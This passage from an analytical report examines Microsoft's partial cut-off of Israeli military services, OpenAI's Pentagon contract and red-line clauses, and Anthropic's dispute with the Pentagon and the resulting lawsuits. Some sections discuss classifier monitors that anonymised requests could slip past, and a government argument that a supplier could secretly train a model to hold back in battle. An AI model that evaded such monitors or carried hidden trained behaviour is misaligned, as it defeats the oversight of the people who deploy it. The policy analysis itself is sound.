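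In the weeks after 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help in finding hostages, outside its normal contracts. Microsoft says it considered each request individually, approving some and refusing others. If so, it had far more control over this work than over the storage contract, because each use needed its permission beforehand. Outsiders have only the company's word for this and do not know what it refused.

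Israel's government is elected, but Microsoft withheld technology from it despite Nadella's principle about elected institutions. One argument for doing so is that the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded cannot vote in Israeli national elections, so they had no elected representatives there to protect them from this use. Microsoft did not make that argument. Smith wrote that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it could decide what to sell and to whom.

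### Protests and dismissals

Microsoft fired several employees who protested. In October 2024 it fired two who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In April 2025 two others interrupted its 50th-anniversary celebrations, and one called Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, a "war profiteer". Windows Report's *Microsoft releases statement amidst Israel Gaza situation*, which covered the May statement, described both as former employees. An engineer who shouted at Nadella during a speech that month also lost his job. In August protesters camped at headquarters, and some then occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four employees within days.

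Microsoft said it punished these people for disruption and breaking its rules, not for their opinions. That distinction is reasonable for the occupation of an office, which few employers would tolerate, but less convincing for the vigil. Colleagues may not have drawn it. They had seen people lose their jobs for accusing the company over Israel, and then, in September, heard the company accept part of the Guardian's accusation. In his message that month, Smith thanked the Guardian but did not mention the protesters. Their charge of complicity in genocide goes far beyond anything Microsoft has conceded, but they were right that the May review did not settle the matter.

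It is impossible to say how much the protests contributed to the decision. They began long before it without leading Microsoft to withdraw any service, whereas the Guardian's article led to a new review within nine days. The protests may still have made the article harder to ignore, and sixty investors had also asked in July for better checks on customers. But in December most shareholders rejected a proposal for an assessment of the company's human rights checks, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

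The partial withdrawal did not satisfy the protesters, because Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry and its cybersecurity work for Israel. In June 2026 they disrupted its developer conference for the third year running (The Arab Daily News' *NO AZURE FOR APARTHEID* (2026)). KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that organisers were still asking the company to cut all ties with the Israeli military a year after the encampment. A technician in Italy resigned and urged his colleagues to use their power as the people who build the technology (ynet's *הצטרפו לאינתיפאדת עובדים. מיקרוסופט מזינה רצח עם בפלסטין* (2026)).

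Microsoft is strengthening the checks it makes before signing national-security contracts. This is probably its most useful reform, because a supplier that will not read a customer's files has its best chance to ask about them before receiving them. Microsoft also opened a channel, Trusted Technology Review, where employees can report suspected misuse of its products, anonymously if they wish. The channel meets some of James Reason's conditions for a reporting system that staff will use, but the company has not yet published how many reports it receives or how it responds to them.

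Secrecy laws may keep the employees with the most to report from reporting it. Some staff hold security clearances from foreign governments, and Microsoft is changing how it oversees them (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*). It has promised to obey the secrecy laws of every country where it works. An engineer in Israel who learns from a classified briefing what a customer is storing could break the law by telling headquarters.

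## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, 2024–2026

Before OpenAI sold anything to the Pentagon, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which had a licence for them. TechRadar reports that several OpenAI employees later disclosed that the Pentagon was using the models in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use. The ban was therefore weaker than it looked even before OpenAI began to relax it.

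### From a ban to a contract

In January 2024 OpenAI dropped "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses. It kept a rule against using its models to hurt people or develop weapons, and said some national-security work, such as cyber defence, fitted its mission. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve systems that detect and stop hostile drones. The Washington Post reported that some employees objected on an internal forum. They asked how OpenAI would keep the military from using the technology against piloted aircraft, and one thought the company was playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive, and other employees supported it. OpenAI could reconcile the partnership with its remaining rule because destroying a drone need not hurt anyone, but the announcement came less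 than a year after it lifted its ban on military use.

OpenAI received its prototype award in June 2025, a month before the Pentagon's joint announcement with OpenAI's rivals. According to Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, the Pentagon wanted tools for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" and immediately paid $2 million of a possible $200 million. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times, OpenAI instead wrote about transforming the Pentagon's "administrative operations". This description was incomplete but not false, like Google's description of its own award.

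In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that executives had spent months considering whether employees would accept this. The difficulty was a clause permitting any lawful use, which OpenAI accepted. It offered the Pentagon the same ChatGPT as the public, with its usual refusals, whereas Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models. Some employees wanted OpenAI to take part so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage.

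Some weeks before the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, OpenAI had therefore decided to give the Pentagon the contract wording it wanted and rely on the model to refuse.

### The announcement of 27 February

In the last week of February, as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon were failing, Altman said that he shared Anthropic's red lines. On the afternoon of 27 February, just after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Altman told a staff meeting that OpenAI might soon have its own agreement. He announced the agreement a few hours later. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes the meeting from a written summary and an attendee's account. Altman told staff that the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack, would not force the company to make a model do something the model had refused to do, and was willing to write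 OpenAI's red lines into the contract.

Executives also told staff that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal. They feared that AI-driven surveillance would threaten democracy, but accepted that security officials "can't do their jobs" without spying abroad. This was fairly candid, but it also meant that OpenAI's promises on surveillance would protect only Americans. Microsoft had cut off services to Israel's defence ministry over the mass surveillance of Palestinians, and OpenAI's published limits would not cover a similar case overseas.

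The timing made the deal look worse. Less than a day after Altman's post, the United States and Israel bombed Iran (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*). Answering questions on X that Saturday, Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". He said OpenAI had hurried to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. If this worked, he said, "we will look like geniuses", and if not, people would go on calling OpenAI careless (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

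OpenAI mostly failed this unusually clear test. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, although Altman had publicly opposed the move. There is little reason to credit OpenAI's example for the agreements other companies reached by May, since Google and xAI had accepted the any-lawful-use clause for unclassified work before OpenAI did.

### The published clauses

On 28 February OpenAI published part of the contract, along with three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The excerpt in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. The Pentagon decides its own operational requirements, so that phrase does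 not restrain it much. The clauses that correspond to the red lines come next, and each is narrower than its red line.

| Red line | Wording in the contract | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
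| No high-stakes automated decisions | It will not take over decisions "that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Monitoring with some constraint, and data that do not count as private |

The weapons clause forbids a use only if the model would direct the weapon independently and a law, regulation or policy already requires human control. The Pentagon would have to obey such a rule even without the contract, but the clause also makes breaking it a breach of contract, which would let OpenAI terminate the agreement.

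How much the clause forbids therefore depends on Pentagon policy, mainly the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which governs autonomy in weapons and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Judgment is not obviously the same as control, since a commander who sends a drone into an area where every vehicle is hostile has used judgment even if the drone then picks its targets alone. The directive's phrase has never had a clear definition (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense (2023)).

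The Pentagon has sometimes described the directive more strictly. An official told NOTUS that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). If Pentagon lawyers applied the contract on that reading, OpenAI's clause would forbid a lot. But they could change their reading, and the published text gives OpenAI no say in that.

The remaining clauses mostly restate existing duties. AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through rigorous testing, which checks whether a weapon works as intended, not whether anyone should use it. Intelligence staff who handle private information must obey the Fourth Amendment (the ban on unreasonable searches), the main surveillance statutes and Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose. The military may use the system for domestic law enforcement only where the Posse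 Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws allow it.

Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and then added "window dressing" to suggest further limits. He was largely right about the published wording on weapons. He was less right about surveillance, because naming the laws may lock in the legal standard, and OpenAI got stronger wording a few days later.

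### Purchased location data

Suppose an office in the Pentagon buys the location records of every phone in an American city from a data broker, a company that trades in personal data. The office then asks the model which phones were at a protest on Saturday and where each one spent that night, which effectively gives it a list of the protesters' homes.

Under the contract as OpenAI first published it, the office had a reasonable case that this was allowed:

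1. The purchase is probably lawful, or at least nobody has clearly established that it is not. Fortune (2026) describes the legality of large-scale analysis of Americans' data as murky.
2. The clause protects "private information", and a lawyer could argue that records on open sale are not private. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* concluded that purchased location, browsing and financial data would have been "up for grabs".
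3. The clause forbids only "unconstrained" monitoring. The office could point to a written procedure, a time limit or a stated foreign intelligence purpose as a constraint.

Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, conceded part of this while answering questions on X. "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets," she wrote, but added that the contract made a prohibition on mass domestic surveillance a binding condition of use. The published part of the contract did not prohibit it in such plain terms.

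Altman then went back to Emil Michael at the Pentagon, and on Monday 2 March OpenAI published two more clauses. The first prohibits anyone from intentionally using the system to spy on "U.S. persons and nationals" in the United States, "consistent with applicable laws". In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The office's request is now forbidden because it involves deliberately tracking people in the United States with purchased data, and the argument that such data are not private no longer makes it permissible.

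The amended agreement still leaves room for some surveillance of Americans. If analysts search the same records for a suspected foreign agent and the model maps the movements of thousands of Americans in the process, the Pentagon could say that it did not track those people deliberately. It could also read "consistent with applicable laws" as permitting any surveillance the law allows, though the second clause makes that reading harder to defend. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group that had found gaps in the first version, called the amendment a significant improvement with respect to surveillance. He added that it did not address autonomous weapons and was not presented as doing so (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

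OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before they could use its services. Mulligan named three of them, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has reportedly bought location data of this kind. For that agency, the exclusion may matter more than the new clauses. However, the announcement could easily mislead readers about how far OpenAI kept from intelligence work. At the time, the company had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*. The announcement was accurate, because Cyber Command is a combatant command rather than an intelligence agency. But Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to run both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

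Axios reported on 2 March that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet signed it. In September OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the company's "signed agreement" reflected the red lines. The signed amendment is not public.

The amendment is also some of the best evidence that a supplier can influence the Pentagon. OpenAI asked for stricter wording after it had signed, when it had less leverage, and the Pentagon agreed within three days. One official said this proved that the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon may have agreed mainly because another public breakdown would have been embarrassing, in which case OpenAI's influence would have depended on unusual circumstances.

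### A later change in weapons policy

The rules the contract refers to can also change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public.

Suppose the new version of the policy lets a commander launch a group of drones into a marked area and leave the choice of each target to software. OpenAI's model, running in a data centre, compares the video feeds and assigns the targets. Whether the contract forbids this depends on what "Department policy" requires, and the Pentagon would say that its policy no longer requires a person to approve each target. On that reading, the restriction no longer applies, even though the contract's wording hasn't changed.

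OpenAI anticipated the objection, saying the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to follow the old standards even if it rewrote them. Mulligan made the same argument, saying OpenAI had accepted the any-lawful-use clause but required the Pentagon to define the relevant laws in the contract.

The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. Bullock concluded that the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants", and that nothing OpenAI had published required it to follow the current policy indefinitely. He thought OpenAI's argument was stronger on surveillance, where the contract did seem to tie the Pentagon to existing interpretations of existing laws. An unpublished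 clause may freeze the weapons policy as well, but even that would preserve less than OpenAI implied, because the 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

The new directive may turn out to be harmless. Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the June memorandum. The rules could also become stricter. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and a way to stop them. If Congress passes it, the law would require some human control, so OpenAI's clause would cover more weapons than it did when the company signed.

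### Cloud, safety stack and cleared staff

OpenAI offered technical and human checks in addition to contract wording, which it never claimed was enough. Mulligan wrote that usage policies on their own "are not a guarantee of anything" and said that Anthropic had depended on them because its classified models ran with some of the usual safeguards reduced or removed.

The first is that its models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a real limit, because a drone that depends on a distant data centre is useless once the enemy jams its radio link. But it excludes fewer weapons than OpenAI suggested. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, argues that the weapon now includes the software that combines sensor data,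 selects targets and decides when to strike. Much of that software can run in a data centre. In the example of the marked area, the drones need only enough computing power to fly to the coordinates they receive.

The second check is the safety stack, which OpenAI said it would control fully. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that the stack includes classifiers, small models that monitor a larger one and can block its actions. OpenAI said it could use them to "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. If so, OpenAI can see more than Microsoft could when it stored recordings for the Israeli military without opening them. A classifier can also stop a request as it is made, which a contract cannot do. But it relies on what the request contains, and a table of coordinates with the names removed may look the same whether it describes foreign soldiers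 or American protesters.

The June memorandum could also weaken this safeguard. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they may grant waivers. OpenAI and the Pentagon could treat the refusals that existed at signing as part of the product, but it is harder to see how OpenAI could later add a stricter filter on its own authority, as it said it could.

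OpenAI's third check is its promise that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop". The 27 February version of the contract, obtained by The Intercept, provides for OpenAI engineers inside the military, including at "combatant commands" and other "warfighting support settings", but their job is to help government staff set up and use the system. They may well notice misuse, but they are not independent inspectors, because their task is to make the product work for the customer. And, as Altman told staff, OpenAI has no say in individual operations. The government blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight", which may set out what powers these people have. No Google or xAI document released so far contains such a section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements.

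OpenAI said that all this gave its deal "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Outsiders cannot check that, because neither contract is public. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, distinguishes the contract that Anthropic signed in 2025 from the one it later refused. OpenAI compared its deal with the first, so the comparison does not show whether OpenAI had accepted terms that Anthropic had turned down.

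The Intercept (2026) complained in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, and that Altman was in effect asking the world to trust him, Trump and Hegseth. According to Kahn, OpenAI had already said that government rules barred it from publishing the whole contract because the contract covers a classified system. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI could publish the parts it chose.

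### How employees responded

In an open letter on Thursday 26 February, before OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon, Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to "stand together" and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers of the letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", said they had no ties to any AI company. They verified that signers were current employees but let them stay anonymous, and about half did (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*).

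The number of OpenAI signers rose from just over 40 on the first evening to 93 in a later count by WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The total for both companies was close to a thousand when TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* appeared. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000, so about 1% or slightly more of its staff had signed, compared with about 0.3% at Google's parent company. Some people who agreed with the letter may have been afraid to sign, even anonymously.

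In their letter, the signers noted that OpenAI was negotiating and warned that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Many of them must have seen Friday's agreement as OpenAI giving in. OpenAI answered that it had refused both uses named in the letter. A signer could reasonably accept or reject this claim, because its truth depends on the conditions in the contract.

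Several employees criticised the deal under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote on X that he did not think the deal "was worth it". He later described the debate inside the company as overwhelming, but said he was proud to work somewhere people could speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who works on safety, wanted independent lawyers to examine the new wording, and reposted analyses for and against OpenAI's reading of it. Other staff asked for outside lawyers to read the full contract and report back to employees. The request was modest, since a lawyer with a security clearance could have done this without publishing anything secret. There is no public sign that OpenAI agreed.

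Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned, objecting to how OpenAI had made the decision. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*. She did not oppose military work, writing that AI "has an important role in national security", and she expressed deep respect for Altman. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear and that it would keep talking to employees.

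Her complaint is more serious for safety culture than a simple objection to war would be. If executives can settle the limits on lethal autonomy in a few days under commercial and political pressure, employees may wonder how carefully they decide whether a new model is safe to release. Altman partly agreed with her. In a message to staff on 2 March, he wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He was apologising for haste and poor communication, not for signing. But the contract changed the same day, so the haste had evidently affected its terms too.

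Other employees thought the critics were being unfair. Gold reported for CNN in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that many employees respected Anthropic's stand, but some were annoyed that observers treated Anthropic as heroic after it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny. Many also accepted that the government needed support in its competition with China. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher who helped answer questions on X, thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", because suppliers would always depend to some extent on how the Pentagon interpreted the terms. His description of government contracts is fair, but it weakens OpenAI's claim to have strong contractual protections.

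It is hard to say how much employees contributed to the amendment, because users were deleting ChatGPT and outside lawyers were criticizing the contract's wording that same weekend. But employees who spoke up saw the company admit a mistake and improve the contract within days, and no report suggests that OpenAI punished any of them. By those measures, speaking up worked better at OpenAI than at Microsoft.

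### The "minimal refusal rates" document

In September 2026 The Intercept published a document that, if genuine and final, would contradict what OpenAI had told its staff. The Pentagon had released it in the newspaper's freedom-of-information lawsuit. It was a version of the 2025 prototype contract, numbered P00003, under which OpenAI would supply "Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) sets out the evidence that OpenAI had accepted this version:

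- A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version with the same number.
- The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received carries a draft mark.
- A Justice Department lawyer who represents the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the document was the signed version.

OpenAI denied this, and Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". By his account, the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Hours after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the government's lawyer told the publication to disregard the lawyer's earlier confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Days later the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct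 one without giving a date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, offered to explain how the mistake had happened and then stopped responding. OpenAI's denial covers every version of the contract, but a Pentagon spokesperson said only that the phrase is not in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which would also be true if an earlier version had contained it and a later one had replaced it.

The correct version does not seem to have come out since, and without it outsiders cannot tell which text the two sides agreed to on 6 February. The lawyer's reversal came after a call to OpenAI, the company with the most to lose. That looks bad, but the same thing would happen if the Pentagon had released the wrong file, as large agencies sometimes do, and OpenAI had pointed this out. The Intercept is not neutral either, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright, though it disclosed this and printed the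 denials in full.

The meaning of the phrase is uncertain too. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks it probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. It could also mean something more innocent, such as a model that will discuss explosives with a bomb-disposal team, and OpenAI could remove refusals of that kind while still blocking mass surveillance. The document does not specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept.

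Both sides' accounts imply that the Pentagon asked for such models. If OpenAI refused, as it says, that supports its claim that it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" for national security work. If it agreed on 6 February, it had promised to make refusals rare, and Altman did not mention this three weeks later when he told employees that the government would respect the model's refusals. The 27 February version, which covers the classified deployment, has the same heading on Mission Models, but the government has blacked out everything beneath it.

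## Anthropic's refusal and its dispute with the Pentagon, 2024–2026

Anthropic spent months refusing the any-lawful-use clause that OpenAI accepted in February 2026, but it had never opposed military work as such. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history of the relationship in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

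Anthropic also loosened its rules for these customers. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon's partners let them analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic presents itself as a company founded to make AI safe, so it had to explain why it was supplying AI to the military. It argued that democracies need strong AI to protect themselves from autocracies. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. On this view, a safety-minded company does not make the world safer by staying out of defence, because autocracies will build and use the technology anyway.

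The Pentagon also makes this adversary argument. Amodei supported it by saying that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the company's figure is roughly right, Anthropic was probably sincere about China, but the figure is not evidence that giving Claude to the Pentagon makes democracies safer.

The argument for defending democracy also doesn't justify uses of AI that damage democracy at home. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". By then he was arguing with the Pentagon about where that line should be.

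### The two exceptions

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In his statement of 26 February 2026, Amodei defended these two restrictions on quite different grounds from each other.

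His objection to mass domestic surveillance would apply even if Claude never made a mistake. He called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He accepted that some of it may be legal, but only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. His example was the commercial data on Americans that agencies can buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own, but a model can combine many records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do this for millions of people at once.

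Amodei's view that his company should not support some lawful uses contradicts the principle behind the any-lawful-use clause. Yet he also wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He reconciled the two a week later by distinguishing broad areas of use, where a supplier may set limits, from individual operations, where it may not (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). The distinction works for clear cases but fails when someone has to decide whether a particular search of phone records counts as "mass" surveillance, because that is a decision about an individual operation.

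The exception covers only Americans. Amodei supported "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", so Anthropic's red line protects people abroad no more than OpenAI's does. One possible defence is that a government that watches its own voters can weaken the elections that hold it in check, while spying on foreigners does not do so directly. But Amodei did not make that argument in his statement, and it might not reassure foreigners under surveillance.

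He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he thought they would not work well enough. He defined them as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He argued that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

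Anthropic was therefore offering to help develop the kind of weapon that it would not yet supply. Its refusal was technical, like David Parnas's, but Parnas had explained what testing would be necessary and why nobody could do it. Amodei gave no error rate, test or threshold in his statement, so outsiders cannot judge when a model would be good enough. He also said that such weapons need oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", a condition that a more accurate model would not meet by itself.

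Anthropic separated the two arguments less in private. In emails to Emil Michael at the Pentagon, Amodei also raised a reliability problem with surveillance, warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how the models fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. But Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Both explanations may well be true, though a Pentagon official could reasonably conclude that better engineering would not end the disagreement.

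The exceptions left most military work open. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's existing uses, and called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy". Suppose Claude picks ten targets from drone video and an officer approves each one after looking at it for a few seconds. This system would not count as a fully autonomous weapon under Amodei's definition, because a human is in the loop. He did not say how much checking that human would have to do.

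### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth made some serious arguments in a public post, but drew attention away from them by accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal".

One argument was that elected government should set the military's rules. If every supplier adds its own list of forbidden uses, those rules will depend partly on which company's software an officer is using, and the company can change its mind. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. An officer facing a swarm of incoming drones cannot wait for the company to answer the phone. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, since the alternative was a ban with no exceptions, but it would have given the company a say in an urgent military decision.

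The Pentagon could make a similar argument about surveillance. The Fourth Amendment and several statutes already restrict what the military may do to Americans. If Congress thinks the government should not buy location data, it can forbid the purchases. A company that blocks what Congress has chosen to allow substitutes its own judgment for the legislature's. Amodei was probably right that the law lags behind the technology, but that does not settle who should fill the gap. His best reply is that Anthropic was only declining to sell something, and that Congress and the Pentagon were free to go ahead without it.

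The argument about control of the model is the hardest to dismiss. Michael wrote in a memorandum of 2 March that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. The claim about disabling it turned out to be wrong, because Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. But the Pentagon will want newer models, which Anthropic trains, and nobody can fully determine what training has put into a model. The government's lawyers argued that a company with strong moral views could secretly train the next version to hold back in certain situations, and the Pentagon might find out only in battle.

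Two of the three appeals judges found this persuasive at a hearing in May. Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Thayer (2026) made the point more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to one that supplies a vital tool and "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it.

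This argument is weak because it applies to every AI supplier. Government lawyers conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. OpenAI says it fully controls a safety stack that can block requests as users make them. That is more power than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI. The difference was that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic. A customer may stop buying from a supplier it does not trust, but the Pentagon went further, even though Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

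### From ultimatum to designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, and whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said nothing about the model being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs.

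Amodei complained that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. Both could be true, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more worrying. But Hegseth presented the threats as alternative punishments for the same refusal, so they look more like pressure than the result of a security assessment.

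Anthropic refused on Thursday, writing that it "cannot in good conscience accede". On Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer that supplies the military from using Claude to answer customers' emails. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

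Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. That morning Michael, who had just described the company as hostile in his memorandum, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The formal letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei told customers on 5 March that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He promised to go to court, but also to keep supplying the military at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it.

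### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, a 2010 law known as section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under the 2018 act. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, but on 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

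Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 is aimed at adversaries who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" sensitive military systems. She held that Congress meant secret attacks, and that a supplier openly disputing contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond.

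Her conclusion that the security concern was a pretext rested largely on the order of events:

- Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday. Michael wrote the four-page memorandum justifying it on the following Monday.
- The Pentagon's own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract.
- On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates.
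- In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

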